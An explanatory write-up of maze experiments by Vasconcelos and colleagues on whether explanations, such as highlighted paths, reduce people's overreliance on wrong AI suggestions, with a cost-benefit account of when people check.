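The paper does not state the unit, but log-odds are usual for yes-or-no decisions. If the unit is log-odds, the highlighted path divided the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a large maze by about 5.7, which would lower overreliance from 60% to 21%, for example.

The first three rows come from 340 participants, half of whom saw highlighted paths. The data on written directions, such as "left, up, right", come from another 170. The directions described the same path as the highlighting but did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, presumably because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. An explanation can therefore fail to help people spot an error even when it contains all the information they need.

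Explanations clearly reduced overreliance in large mazes, but their effect in small mazes is unclear. It is less certain that they work better in large mazes, because the interval for small mazes is wide enough that the two effects could be equal. Without explanations, people also accepted far fewer wrong suggestions in small mazes than in large ones, which left less overreliance to reduce.

### The cost of checking

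Vasconcelos and colleagues explain overreliance as a choice. Checking a suggestion takes time and effort, and people do it when they expect the benefit to be worth the cost. In a simple version of this account, someone who cares only about money checks a suggestion if

chance that the AI is wrong × bonus > cost of checking

With a 20% chance of error and a bonus of 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents. Participants in most of the studies earned 4 dollars for 20 minutes, so they earned 10 cents in 30 seconds. If following a highlighted path takes 10 seconds and solving a large maze takes two minutes, it is worth checking the path but not solving the maze.

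The study of bonuses, with 114 participants, supports the account, since people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned more. It also reproduced the benefit of highlighted paths in large mazes. But money cannot be the whole explanation, because highlighted paths also reduced overreliance in the first studies, which paid no bonus. Even a bonus of 1 cent makes checking worth only 0.2 cents, less than the value of a second of a participant's time. People must also have cared about being right or enjoyed the puzzle. The researchers' account allows for such benefits, but including them makes it harder to predict when people will check.

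Another study measured how much people valued the explanations. The 76 participants repeatedly chose between a maze without an explanation for 100 credits and a maze with one for fewer credits. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one. In a medium maze, 19 credits were worth about 2 cents.

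The most successful explanation changed the path from red to blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, but each faced only about three, so the true rate could be 6% or more. The colour change also marks exactly where the AI went wrong, which is more than explaining its answer. A real system that could detect its own errors so reliably could correct them before making a suggestion.

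Outside mazes, it is hard to produce explanations that are much quicker to check than the task is to do. In a 2023 article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos said that developers have few techniques for producing them and may need to build some. The researchers had earlier tried two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia articles, but stopped them early because there seemed to be no large effect. They suspect that even the harder version, with five paragraphs to search, was too easy because many participants skimmed for key words.

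Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the highlighted path to the line of predicted moves that a chess engine shows after its recommendation. A chess line is much harder to check. Anyone can check a maze path by following it once to see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To check a chess line, the player must also consider replies the engine did not show, any of which might refute the recommended move.

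A highlighted reason makes a suggestion easier to understand and judge, and the person only has to accept or reject the suggestion. Choosing the right exit in a maze completes the task, whereas a chess player has to keep playing after choosing the right move.
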